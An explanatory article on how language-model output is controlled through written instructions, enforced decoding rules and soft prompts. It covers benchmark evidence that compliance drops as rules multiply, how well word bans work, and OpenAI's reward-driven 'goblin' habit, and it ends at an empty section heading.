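# Instructions, enforced rules and soft prompts: how language models are controlled, and why they still repeat themselves and invent answers

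## How a language model writes, and where its output can be controlled

A large language model is a neural network that reads text and computes the probability of each possible next piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, as do coding assistants. People who build on a model usually want something narrower than likely text, such as an answer in French or a file that another program can parse. They can train the model further to get it, but this costs money and risks spoiling behaviour they wanted to keep. They can also control the model from outside with plain-language instructions, a program that forbids certain output, or learned vectors called soft prompts. With any of these methods, models still sometimes get stuck repeating themselves or confidently answer a question that has no answer.

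### From text to scores

A language model works on tokens, which are words or parts of words. A small program, the tokenizer, splits the text into tokens before the model runs. In *Transformer Explainer* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2024), the example phrase "Data visualization empowers" becomes four tokens, "Data", "visualization", "em" and "powers". Each token has a fixed position in the model's vocabulary, which corresponds to one row of a large table of numbers, the embedding matrix. That row is the token's embedding, a vector (a list of numbers) that represents the token in all the model's later calculations. *Understanding Transformers and Attention Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the sizes for two open models. Llama 3 70B has about 128,000 tokens with 8,192 numbers each, and Gemma 3 27B has about 262,000 tokens with 5,376 numbers each. The Llama table therefore holds about a billion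 numbers, all set by training.

An embedding fresh from the table is the same wherever its token occurs. "Crane" gets the same vector in a sentence about building sites and in one about the southern sky. Attention is the step that brings in the surroundings. From the vector at each position the model computes a query, a key and a value. It compares the query at position i with the key at each position j, turns the results into weights that add up to one, and takes the average of the values under those weights:

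y_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j, where a_ij is proportional to exp(q_i · k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors. The sum runs only over positions up to and including i, so a position cannot draw on later text. This restriction is called the causal mask. Many such attention "heads" run in parallel, and another small network then processes the result at each position. The model repeats this whole block many times, then converts the vector at the last position into one raw score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary.

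A model processes the system prompt (text that a developer places before the conversation to set the model's behaviour), the user's question and its own half-finished answer as one sequence. This is the part of the design that matters most for controlling a model. Special tokens mark who wrote which part, but they go through the same mixing as all the other tokens, and nothing in the arithmetic makes a rule binding.

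### From scores to a token

Logits can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax turns them into probabilities, and a setting called temperature, T, adjusts how sharply it does so. In the form that Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, use, the probability of token i with logit z_i is

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature widens the gaps between tokens, and a high one narrows them. The formula breaks down at T = 0, so software takes the token with the highest logit, which is called greedy decoding. Above zero, the software draws a token at random according to the probabilities, often after discarding the unlikely ones. The most common way to discard them, top-p, keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, then rescales those probabilities to sum to one.

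Suppose a user asks a model for a JSON list of the 88 constellations recognised by the International Astronomical Union. JSON is a text format for data that programs can read. Each entry should give the constellation's name and the person who introduced it, or "unknown" if nobody knows. The model has just written the quotation mark that opens the first name. For simplicity, assume that only three tokens could come next, with logits 3, 1 and 0.

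| Next token | Logit | T = 1 | T = 1, top-p 0.9 | T = 0.5 | T = 0.5, top-p 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andromeda | 3 | 0.844 | 0.881 | 0.980 | 1 |
| Orion | 1 | 0.114 | 0.119 | 0.018 | 0 |
| Aquila | 0 | 0.042 | 0 | 0.002 | 0 |

At T = 1 the exponentials are 20.09, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 23.80, gives the probabilities in the third column. The probability of "Andromeda" is below 0.9, so top-p also keeps "Orion", which brings the total to 0.958. Halving the temperature doubles every logit before the exponential. This raises the probability of "Andromeda" above 0.9, so top-p removes everything else. The software still draws at random, but with only one candidate left, the result is the same as in greedy decoding.

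Holtzman and colleagues introduced top-p because GPT-2, a 2019 model, wrote incoherent text when tokens were drawn from its whole vocabulary. They blamed the tail of the distribution, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Top-p looks only at probability, and *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) objects that it can therefore cut good continuations. After "My name", for example, GPT-2 gives "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p can cut "was". In other cases the cut removes a word that doesn't belong. In an example from *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs* (2024), the Chinese word for "fox" has a 16% chance of appearing in an English sentence when p is 0.75, and no chance when p is 0.7.

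The software then appends the chosen token to the sequence and the model computes again, until it produces a token that marks the end or reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is therefore the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given all the ones before. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that greedy decoding, which picks the most likely token at every step, can miss a more likely sequence that begins with a less likely token. Ordinary decoding also doesn't go back to change earlier tokens. A model may correct a mistake further on, and reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before answering, often do. But the mistaken token stays in the sequence and continues to influence what follows.

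### Why a model follows instructions at all

A request does more than set a topic because of how the model is trained. The first and longest stage of training is plain prediction of text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example of a model at that point. Given the text "The president of the united states in 2006 was", Llama 3.1 405B Base continued with George W. Bush, then went on to the governor of Florida, an online gambling law and the calendar of the year 2009. Instruction tuning comes next and trains the model on requests paired with good answers. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score may come from a second model fitted to human ratings, or from an automatic check such as comparing a mathematical result with the known solution. For open-ended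 tasks, *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a newer arrangement in which a judge model marks the answer against a list of criteria, which makes the training depend heavily on the judge. The later stages are short. For the 32-billion-parameter version of Olmo 3, a model whose makers published every stage of its training, Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, report about 47 days of text prediction and about nine days for everything after it. The later stages give the model a tendency to comply with requests, and like everything else it has learned, this tendency takes the form of a shift in probabilities.

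### Three places to intervene

Written instructions enter at the start, as part of the model's input. The developer of the constellation list might write "Return only JSON. Give exactly 88 entries. If nobody knows who introduced a constellation, write unknown." These stated rules become tokens, then embeddings, and if they work as intended, they raise the logits of a brace at the beginning and of "unknown" in the right places through attention. They don't rule out other output, so a friendly opening sentence, which would make the file unreadable to a program, keeps some probability, and the software may draw it on some run.

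A soft prompt is a set of learned vectors that enters the model just past the embedding table, at almost the same point as a written prompt. A written prompt can use only the table's rows, of which Llama 3 70B has 128,000, while a soft prompt can use any vectors of the right length, including ones that match no word. Placing twenty of them before the constellation request would add 163,840 adjustable numbers for that model. A training procedure tunes these numbers on example requests and desired answers while the model's own weights stay fixed. Researchers disagree about how to classify the method. Wang and colleagues call it prompting because it acts through the input. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) groups it with forms of fine-tuning because it needs training data and a training run. Like words, the vectors shift the probabilities of tokens but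 make no token impossible.

The last place where output can be controlled is between the logits and the draw. Once the model has opened a JSON object with a brace, the format allows only a quotation mark, a closing brace or blank space. A program can enforce this rule by setting every other logit to minus infinity. The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so softmax gives those tokens no probability. The same program could count entries, block the closing bracket until the 88th and then force it. It cannot tell whether an entry is true. "Unknown" and "Johannes Hevelius" are equally valid strings, so the choice between them still depends on the model.

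A program at this point can also make a token more likely without forcing it. In *A Plug-and-Play Method for Controlled Text Generation*, Pascual, Egressy and colleagues (2021) tried to make GPT-2 include given keywords in a story. They added a bonus to each token's score in proportion to its similarity in meaning to the next keyword, and increased the bonus as the text approached its maximum length. If a keyword was still missing when the text had almost reached that length, the bonus became infinite, which forced the word to appear. Readers found the stories no less fluent as a result. But when the team required five unrelated words in 90 tokens, the text was markedly less natural by an automatic measure.

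There is also a fourth place, inside the network, where activation steering adds a vector to the model's intermediate states while it runs.

### What counts as reliable control

*GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) uses two terms from control theory to describe whether a model can produce a desired output at all. An output is reachable if some input produces it from a given starting conversation, and a model is controllable over a range of outputs if it can reach all of them from every starting conversation. The researchers asked three models of three to four billion parameters for stories at a given level of formality, from 0 to 1, and told the model after each attempt how far off it was. Without examples, none of the three was fully controllable within five turns. With five examples in the prompt, two were. Even when an output is reachable, a request for it may miss: a 14-billion-parameter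 model was off by about 0.25 on average, where random answers would be off by 0.33. Control improved with model size in these experiments, so the figures are weak evidence about the leading systems of late 2026, although the distinction between what a model can produce and what it produces on request applies at any size.

Control over a property of the output is reliable when the output has that property at a known, high rate, and keeps that rate when someone repeats the request, rewords it or makes another request of the same kind. Ostermann and colleagues define a reliable method similarly, as one whose behaviour is stable under repetition and variation. The rate must also be high, because a model that always fails is stable too. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) score consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is how often the model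 succeeds. A model that succeeds half the time scores 0, while one that always succeeds and one that always fails both score 1. Rewording can lower even a high success rate. In *Revisiting the Reliability of Language Models in Instruction-Following*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that GPT-5 passed 95.9% of the prompts in a standard test, but its score fell by 18.3% in relative terms when it had to pass ten close variants of each prompt.

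An enforced rule holds on every run, unless the program has a bug or the length limit cuts the text short, because tokens that would break the rule have zero probability. For a stated rule, the only evidence is a count of successes, and even a high success rate doesn't guarantee that the rule will always hold. A method that fails 3% of the time will still pass a test of a hundred runs without a failure about once in every twenty such tests.

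A model is also less likely to get a whole answer right than any single part of it. If it gets each constellation entry right 99% of the time, and the errors are independent, all 88 are right in only 41% of answers. When a single error spoils the result, the relevant figure is therefore the perfect-response rate, the share of answers that break none of the rules given. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports that the GPT-4 of that year followed 83.6% of individual instructions but followed all of them in only 76.9% of prompts.

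All of these numbers depend on how a person or program judges whether the model kept a rule. Zhou and colleagues used only rules that a simple program can check, such as a word count or a required closing phrase, but some answers were still hard to judge. A model told to end an email with "P.S. I do like the cake" may put the sentence in bold, which a simple character comparison records as a failure. Their looser check strips such formatting and also tries dropping the first or last line, but it may pass an answer that broke a word limit.

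In the constellation list, a program can confirm that the file parses and that it holds 88 different names from the official list. Checking whether "unknown" is in the right places takes a reference work or a judge, and the judge is now usually another language model. *Deconstructing Instruction-Following* (2026) compared one such judge, the small model GPT-4o-mini, with two human experts on rules about meaning and on business and legal requirements. Its agreement with them was 0.82 and 0.83, while the experts agreed with each other at 0.94. Model judges do much worse on length rules, so a claimed success rate for a word limit is weak evidence if a language model did the counting. *Bridging Auxiliary Constraints to Resolve Instruction Following in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports chance-corrected agreement with humans below 0.50 on these rules, and a false-positive rate above 18%.

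## Plain-language instructions and how compliance falls as they accumulate

Written instructions are quick and easy to add. The developer of the constellation list can type "sort the entries alphabetically" in a few seconds, without training anything or writing a program, and add another line when a user next complains. Prompts grow long this way. *AGENTIF* (2025) collected the instructions of real agent applications, in which a model carries out tasks with tools such as a web browser. They average 1,723 words and 11.9 separate requirements. Kutomanov (2026) notes in *Instruction Capacity*, a review of the field, that even the best model in the *AGENTIF* test followed fewer than 30% of these instructions completely.

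### A trained skill and its tests

Following instructions became a standard goal of training only in the early 2020s, and Kutomanov traces this to two projects, FLAN and InstructGPT. FLAN was a model of 137 billion parameters, fine-tuned on more than 60 tasks that were each described by an instruction in ordinary language. On kinds of task absent from that training, it beat the larger GPT-3, which had no instruction tuning, in 20 of 25 cases. For InstructGPT, OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 to follow instructions and then used reinforcement learning based on people's ratings. Raters preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The ability to follow instructions therefore carries over to new tasks, and a small model can be better at it than a large one.

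IFEval, the 2023 test by Zhou and colleagues, measures this skill with about 500 prompts, using 25 types of rule that a program can check. In a sample prompt from Inspect Evals' *IFEval*, a ready-to-run version of the test, the model must summarize the Wikipedia page on Raymond III, Count of Tripoli, in at least 300 words, with no commas and at least three highlighted sections. The program checks only those three rules, so a summary about the wrong person would pass if it followed them. IFEval prompts have at most three rules each, and the best models now pass nearly all of the prompts. The research institute Ai2 has since published a harder test of the same kind, IFBench.

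### The arithmetic of many rules

The calculation for the 88 constellation entries works for rules too. If a model keeps each rule with probability r, independently of the others, the probability that it keeps all n of them is

P = rⁿ

If a model follows each rule 95% of the time (r = 0.95), it follows all of them in 60% of answers when there are ten rules, 13% when there are 40 and under 2% when there are 80. To get 90% of answers fully right with 80 rules, it must follow each rule 99.87% of the time, breaking it in only about one answer in 760.

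The formula assumes that r stays the same as the list grows and that failures are independent. Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues (2025) provide data to check both assumptions in *When Instructions Multiply*. They attached one to ten rules to each of 216 writing tasks, drawing the rules from 15 types and choosing them so that none contradicted another. GPT-4o kept a single rule 94% of the time. At that rate it should have kept all ten in 54% of answers, but it did so in only 21%, because r had dropped to 85% with ten rules in the prompt. Raising 0.85 to the tenth power gives 20%, almost exactly the observed figure. Harada and colleagues made the same comparison rule by rule for six models. At ten rules, multiplying the rates measured in isolation gave a perfect-response rate that was off by 0.34 on average, compared with 0.02 when they used the rates measured with all ten present.

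So the power law works, but only with a value of r that a developer can't know before testing the whole list. Harada and colleagues therefore fitted a curve that needs only the number of rules:

P(n) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(a + bn)))

Here a and b are constants estimated from test runs, and b is negative. Each added rule multiplies the odds of a perfect answer by the same factor, e^b. For long lists the curve is much like rⁿ, but it can start flatter, so it suits a model whose compliance barely drops over the first few rules. It also came within 0.02 of the measured result on average at ten rules. It extrapolates less well. When fitted on prompts with up to five rules, it missed the ten-rule result by 0.15.

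Adding more rules reduces compliance with some rules far more than with others. In a second test, on Python code, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines under 80 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but 2% of the time when there were five others. The other rules included a licence notice and a description of every function, both of which add text that can run past the limit. Kutomanov argues that this problem affects nearly all such tests. Rules that apply to the same text restrict how each one can be met, so the task itself gets harder as the list grows, and it is impossible to tell from the scores how much of the decline comes from the harder task and how much from the model losing track of the rules.

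Newer models show the same pattern. Vasileva (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, gave 15 models between one and twelve rules, drawn from 36 types. Some were hard, such as writing a sentence that correctly states its own word count. On average, the models followed a single rule 72% of the time, and each added rule reduced the rate to about 92% of its previous level. GPT-5.5 did best, but with seven rules it followed all of them in fewer than half of its responses. Claude Opus 4.7 fell below half at six rules, and twelve of the 15 models did so at three or fewer.

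Failures in this test were almost independent. The average correlation between two rules failing in the same answer was 0.067, on a scale where 1 means they always fail together. The correlation was strongest where breaking one rule also broke another. For example, an answer with the wrong number of sentences also breaks an acrostic that needs one sentence per letter. But Vasileva had a program discard every set of rules that no answer could satisfy, which removed about 98% of the candidate sets at twelve rules. Developers rarely screen their prompts that way. Elder, Duesterwald and Muthusamy (2025), in *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale*, found that tension and conflict between instructions increase with their number, and that this helps to explain the decline.

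### Eighty rules at once

*Prompt Design at Scale* (Eliav, 2026) tested up to 160 rules and also varied how the prompt presented them. Five models each wrote short essays. Every list included the same five rules: a word-count range, a number of paragraphs, a first word, a closing sentence and a ban on exclamation marks. The rest required or forbade particular words. The list was formatted as markdown (text with simple formatting marks), plain text, prose or a table, and was placed in either the system prompt or the user's message. Each model made 20 attempts at each combination of format and position, which gave 160 essays per model for each list length. The table gives the percentage of essays that broke no rule, next to the formula's predictions for two fixed values of r.

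| Rules | r = 0.95 | r = 0.99 | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Qwen 35B | Qwen 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.9 | 90.4 | 93.8 | 91.9 | 85.0 | 72.5 | 58.8 |
| 20 | 35.8 | 81.8 | 75.0 | 82.5 | 59.4 | 45.0 | 35.0 |
| 40 | 12.9 | 66.9 | 23.8 | 31.2 | 11.9 | 10.0 | 9.4 |
| 80 | 1.7 | 44.8 | 0 | 1.9 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 |
| 120 | 0.2 | 29.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 160 | 0.0 | 20.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

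At 80 rules, four of 800 essays followed every rule, three by Gemini and one by Qwen 27B. With more than 80 rules, none did, in any format or placement.

A model could score zero here and still follow most of the rules. If failures were independent, the results at 40 rules would mean that the models kept each rule 94% to 97% of the time, and Gemini's three perfect essays at 80 rules would mean about 95%. A model that kept each of 80 rules 93% of the time would write a perfect essay about once in 330 attempts, so a run of 160 would more likely than not contain none. The zeros are also consistent with much worse compliance, because a model that breaks five rules in every essay scores the same as one that breaks fifty.

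Qwen 27B, the smallest model in the table, stays close to the 0.95 column up to 80 rules. Claude Sonnet 5 starts above the 0.99 column and then falls much faster than it could with any fixed r, so its per-rule rate must have dropped as the list grew. The true drop is probably larger than the table shows, because the five fixed rules are harder than the word rules and their share of the list falls from half at ten rules to an eighth at 40.

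Formatting made little difference for most models. None gained reliably from markdown, and Qwen 35B followed 4.8 percentage points more of its 160 rules when they were in plain text. Gemini was the exception. With 80 rules, its compliance was 10.7 points lower when the list was in prose than in plain text, and 15 points lower when it was in a table. Many of the affected answers contained only a fragment of what looked like the model's private checking of the rules, instead of an essay. Placement mattered at least as much, but its effect differed between models. With 160 rules, moving the list from the system prompt to the user's message raised Claude Haiku's per-rule compliance by 6.6 points, lowered Gemini's by 8.7 and left Claude Sonnet 5's about the same. Developers have to test this for each model because one model's result is a poor guide to another's.

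### Hundreds of keywords

Other tests give far higher limits. *How Many Instructions Can LLMs Follow at Once?* (Jaroslawicz, Whiting and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFScale, a test in which a model writes a business report that must include between 10 and 500 given words. A program checks for each exact word, so "accountable" doesn't satisfy a request for "accountability". The model had to try again if its report was a bare list of words or if a judge model found it incoherent.

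Compliance fell in three patterns across the 20 models. The reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed nearly perfect up to 150 keywords or more, then declined and became erratic. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined steadily. Claude 3.5 Haiku and Llama 4 Scout dropped steeply almost at once, then levelled out at between 7% and 15% of the keywords included. With 500 keywords, the best model included 68% and missed about 160. As the lists grew, models increasingly left keywords out altogether instead of using variants. Part of the difficulty was that the reports were short. With 500 keywords, o3 wrote only about 1,500 tokens, so roughly every third word had to be a keyword.

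Those scores went out of date within a year. Arize, which sells monitoring software for AI agents, re-ran the test in May and published the results as *Models got an order of magnitude better at following instructions* (2026). It first reproduced the old curves on three of the original models. Newer models included all 500 words, so Arize enlarged the vocabulary to 10,000 to find their limits. DeepSeek V4 Pro began to drop words at around 750 and missed nearly half of 2,000. Claude Opus 4.7 included about half of 5,000, after Arize had removed words that set off its safety filter. GPT-5.5 included 99% of the words in lists of up to 5,000, apart from one dip.

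A model that includes 99 percent of 5,000 keywords still leaves out about 50, so even this result is compatible with a perfect-response rate of zero. Models of the same year can include 500 keywords yet fail to write one essay that follows all 120 rules, because the tasks differ. A report in IFScale can be any length, and a keyword counts wherever it appears. Eliav's essays had to stay within a word count while including required words and avoiding forbidden ones, so the rules competed for the same few sentences. Vasileva's results are consistent with this explanation. Across the 15 models, compliance with rules about structure, such as a number of words or paragraphs, fell twice as fast per added rule as compliance with rules about vocabulary. A figure such as "2,000 instructions" therefore measures how many separate items a model can keep track of, and is a much weaker guide to how well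 it would follow 2,000 requirements of the kind found in a real system prompt.

### Counting in identical rules

Kutomanov tried to remove this ambiguity by giving every rule the same form. The model receives a text of random one-syllable nouns, ten to a line, and a list of replacements such as "lake -> stone". It must copy the text, replacing every occurrence of each listed word. The text has no meaning to preserve, each rule applies to its own word, and the replacement words never occur in the original, so no rule makes another harder to keep. A program works out the one correct answer and compares it with the model's copy line by line. Each place where a word needs replacing counts as one trial, and the program records its position in the text and the rule's position in the list.

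Kutomanov estimated that GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, could follow 37 to 38 replacement rules and still make 95% of replacements correctly, based on 2,958 requests and 642,430 trials. This capacity fell to 18 or 19 rules when every word in the text needed replacing, so the number of replacements matters as well as the number of rules. With 37 rules, the model would copy the whole text correctly only about 15% of the time if each rule applied once and failures were independent.

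The number does not apply to current models, which are far stronger. The method is more useful, because anyone can generate new tasks of the same kind for another model and get a figure in the same unit. But the tasks are less realistic, because replacing nouns requires no judgement about tone or content. Nobody has yet shown that capacity measured this way predicts how a model handles an ordinary prompt.

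### Order, reminders and second attempts

A rule's position in a list may affect whether a model follows it. In short lists, position hardly matters. Vasileva shuffled up to twelve rules and found almost no correlation between a rule's position and whether the model followed it. In IFScale, models broke later rules more often than earlier ones, and the gap was widest at 150 to 200 rules. Beyond 300 it shrank, as models dropped rules from all parts of the list. Putting the most important rules first may therefore help in medium-length lists, but it isn't a safe policy for every model. An earlier study that Kutomanov reviews found that GPT-4 favoured early items while Llama 3 8B favoured late ones.

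Repeating the rules at the end of the prompt has given larger gains in two studies described by Kutomanov. In a 2024 test by Epstein and colleagues, models answered questions about images over as many as 20 turns while up to six rules accumulated. Restating all the rules at the end of the input raised the share that the models followed by 22.3 points. In 2026 Mittal combined up to five formatting rules with a second task, and repeating the instruction at the end often restored joint compliance to 90–100%. The models could evidently follow these rules but had failed to pick them up from earlier in the text. Neither study went beyond six rules, so it is unknown whether a reminder helps as much with 80.

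Asking the model to plan first doesn't seem to help. Vasileva compared a prompt that required a plan with one of equal length that didn't, and the models could handle about the same number of rules with either. Having a model check and revise its own answer, or taking the best of five attempts, raised that number by one or two. If the five attempts had been independent, they should have raised the perfect-response rate by 51 to 54 points at the most favourable list length, but they raised it by only 22 to 24, so a model that breaks a rule once tends to break it again on the next try. Elder and colleagues repaired answers after the model had written them, which raised per-rule compliance by up to seven points with two instructions and up to four with ten.

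The remaining option is to shorten the list. Eliav suggests dividing the rules among several requests, or adding a separate checking step, once there are about 40 of them. *AGENTIF* also recommends breaking long instructions into smaller tasks. Splitting the rules helps only if something checks each part, because eight requests with ten rules each still have 80 chances to fail. However, r should be higher in each request, and a failed part is quick to redo.

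### Rules over a long conversation

Models can also follow a rule less reliably as a conversation goes on. In *SEQUOR*, Canaverde, Alves and colleagues (2026) extracted 1,446 rules from real conversations with chatbots, such as "Don't use any pronouns", and tested eleven models in simulated conversations of 50 turns. When the user gave one rule at the start, accuracy fell by 26% on average between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% when the user gave three rules at the start, and by 63% when the user gave three rules one at a time.

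Part of that last figure comes from the number of rules, which rises from one in the first turn to three in the last. But models also ended up less accurate than when they received the same number of rules together at the start, so rules scattered through a conversation are harder to keep than rules in one place. This fits the gain from restating them. When the user replaced a rule with a new one, accuracy returned to its starting level and then fell faster than before.

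Some of the models may have lost the text of a rule, because the software removed the oldest turns when a conversation became too long for the model to read. This can't explain the results of one version of the test, in which every active rule had appeared within the previous 15 turns and average accuracy still fell by 27%. Accuracy fell less for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite. It dropped by 9% in that version, 25% with three rules from the start and 40% when the rules accumulated.

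### When a model does the marking

A judge model produced the scores in SEQUOR. Canaverde and colleagues tested it on answers written to obey or break a given rule. It wrongly failed 11.5% of the compliant answers and missed only 0.7% of the violations. The judge received one answer and one rule at a time, without the conversation, so a steady error of this size would lower the scores at every turn but couldn't by itself make them decline over the conversation. It does distort comparisons between one rule and three, because if the judge's errors are independent, an answer that follows all three rules passes only 69% of the time.

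Judges can also be too lenient, and by a much wider margin. Harada and colleagues had GPT-4o mark answers that a program had already checked. With five rules, the program found 57.4% of the answers perfect, while the judge passed 81.5%. With ten rules, the figures were 21.3% and 65.7%. If failures are independent, a perfect-response rate of 21.3% means that about 14% of the individual rules were broken, while the judge's 65.7% implies only 4%, so the judge missed roughly seven violations in ten. Each added rule gives the judge another chance to miss a violation, so its pass rate becomes more inflated as the list grows, which hides much of the decline that the test is meant to measure.

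## Which kinds of instruction fail: prohibitions, conflicts and trained habits

Long lists of instructions can cause failures, but a model can also break a single clear rule when something else makes the wrong tokens likely. The forbidden word may be the natural answer, training may have rewarded the unwanted behaviour, or the user may have asked for the opposite of what the developer wrote.

### Does naming a forbidden thing make it likelier?

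People often advise against prohibitions in prompts, because a ban on mentioning Paris puts the word "Paris" in the prompt. Psychologists have found a similar effect in people, who may think of a white bear more after being told not to. The effect is plausible in a language model too, since attention draws on the vector for "Paris" whatever words come before it.

In *Don't Think of the White Bear*, Mann, Saxena and colleagues (2025) tested whether banning a word makes a model more likely to use it. They used nine open models, from GPT-2 to GPT-OSS-20B. Each prompt named a topic, told the model not to mention a certain word, and continued with up to 1,024 tokens of other text. In most of the models, the forbidden word was more probable soon after the ban than after a long stretch of text. This doesn't show that the ban backfired, because a word that has just appeared in a text is often more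 likely to appear again, with or without "do not" in front of it, and this boost could also fade with distance. Some models, including GPT-2, also had no instruction training, so there was little reason to expect them to obey. GPT-OSS-20B showed little or no rebound.

A better test compares the same question with and without the ban. Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, did this with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and 2,500 prompts that each have one obvious one-word answer. For example, the model had to name the capital of France without using the word "Paris". Rana drew 16 answers to each prompt and found that failures depended on p₀, the probability of the word when there was no ban. When p₀ was below 0.2, 5% of answers contained the forbidden word, and when it was 0.8 or more, 44% did. The fitted curve is

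P(violation) = 1 / (1 + exp(2.95 − 2.76 p₀))

though single prompts vary widely around it.

The ban raised the probability of the forbidden word in about 16% of prompts. This happened in 27% of the prompts where the model's most likely answer broke the ban, and in 13% of the others. Naming a word can therefore backfire, but most failures happened because the ban had too little effect. Rana's figures imply that the ban lowered the probability by an average of 0.56 for words with a p₀ of at least 0.8. For words with a p₀ below 0.2, the average barely changed because a few large increases cancelled out many small reductions.

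Rana also found that the forbidden word becomes likely only in the last six of the model's 28 layers. In those layers, attention lowers the word's score, while the small networks that follow attention raise it. For words with a high p₀, the increase in the final layer was 12.4 logits in failures and 9.7 in successes, and attention lowered the score slightly less in failures. The model gave more attention to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures, but also in 93% of successes, so this can't explain the failures. Rana suggests forbidding a category, such as cities, instead of naming the word, but did not test whether this works.

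One-word answers are an extreme case because the model has to avoid the only correct reply. In longer answers, prohibitions can be among the rules that models follow best. Mittal (2026), in *Did You Forget What I Asked?*, took 90 IFEval prompts, six for each of 15 types of rule, and added a second task, such as a trivia question, an arithmetic problem or an article to summarize. Without the second task, three models followed 86% to 89% of the rules. Adding it lowered compliance by 1 to 20 percentage points, depending on the model and the task. The table shows the change for some types of rule when the second task was one arithmetic problem.

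| Rule | o4-mini | DeepSeek-V3.1 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| End with a given phrase | −17 | −50 | −17 |
| Answer in JSON | +6 | −17 | −50 |
| Use a given number of bullet points | −12 | −44 | −11 |
| Use no commas | 0 | −11 | 0 |
| Avoid given words | 0 | 0 | +6 |

Mittal's explanation is that a ban applies at every token, while a closing phrase is due only once, hundreds of tokens after the instruction. A simpler explanation is that the prompts didn't make clear whether some instructions covered only the essay or the whole response. The arithmetic problem came after the writing task, so a model could end its essay with the required phrase, then solve the problem and fail the check. It could also put the essay in JSON and the solution outside it. A ban on commas doesn't have this ambiguity. A model also has little reason to use an essay's forbidden words when solving arithmetic,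 so by Rana's measure these bans were easy to keep. The samples are also small. With six prompts per type and three runs, a drop of 50 points is nine answers out of 18.

Compliance rose when Mittal added a reminder at the end of the prompt, but the gain can't be credited to the reminder alone. The prompts with reminders were also easier because they put the rule under its own heading and left out the original writing task.

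A ban may also remove the words it names and leave the style they belong to. Ikeda and Ishikawa (2026), in *Where the Evidence Lives*, ran a chatbot companion on Slack for about a month with nine colleagues. Its prompt forbade poetic language and listed banned expressions. These appeared in about 1% of the chatbot's messages, compared with 17.4% of the notes it wrote about itself, where the ban didn't apply. Messages and notes are different kinds of text, so the ban may not explain the whole gap. Sensory words that weren't on the list, such as words for sounds, were still about twice as frequent per character in the chatbot's messages as in the colleagues'. The chatbot also used an ellipsis in 13% of its replies, although the prompt forbade ellipses. The developers had strengthened the ban twice before the trial, each time because the model was still too poetic.

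### The goblin habit

A much larger case of a habit that outlasts instructions began with GPT-5.1. After its launch in November 2025, the word "goblin" became 175% more frequent in ChatGPT's answers, mostly in metaphors. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit to Nerdy, one of several personalities users could choose, whose system prompt asked for playful language. Nerdy produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of goblin mentions, or about 78 times as many mentions per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

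The part of the Nerdy prompt that OpenAI published didn't mention creatures. The stronger cause was a reward that OpenAI had used in reinforcement learning to encourage the personality. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same tasks without those words. Training applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet mentions of creatures rose by almost the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. The same weights produce answers with and without the prompt, so a habit trained under the prompt can carry over to other answers. OpenAI also found many creature words in the example answers used to train GPT-5.5. Models had written some of this kind of material, so the habit could reinforce itself.

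OpenAI retired Nerdy in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. GPT-5.5 had already begun training by then. It never had the Nerdy personality, but it mentioned goblins more often than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI therefore added a rule to the prompt for Codex, its coding agent. The rule, which Willison (2026) posted on his blog, bans mention of six named creatures, from goblins to pigeons, and all others unless they are "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. According to TidBITS's *ChatGPT’s Goblin Obsession Evades OpenAI’s Fixes*, which quotes Ars Technica, the rule appears twice in a prompt of more than 3,500 words.

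OpenAI gave no figures for how well this worked, but it presumably expected the rule to have some effect, since it published a command that removes it for users who want the goblins back. *goblin mode 24 hours later*, a small test on the forum LessWrong, compared several GPT models with and without the whole Codex prompt, using ten samples per question. Asked for a favourite word that starts with "g" and ends with "n", GPT-5.2 chose "goblin" eight times without the prompt and never with it. But asked to name a creature starting with "g", GPT-5.4 answered "goblin" three times with the prompt and never without it. GPT-5.5, the model for which OpenAI wrote the rule, produced no goblins with or without the prompt, so the test can't show whether the rule suppresses them.

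Users' reports aren't evidence that the rule failed either, because OpenAI had put it in the Codex prompt and the reports involve other software. A TidBITS writer found "the spreadsheet goblin" and several others in a ChatGPT conversation days after OpenAI's explanation. Gizmodo described a user's logs in which a GPT-5.5 agent running in OpenClaw, a separate agent program, used the word several times in a day. These reports do confirm that the habit was real.

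### When the system prompt and the user disagree

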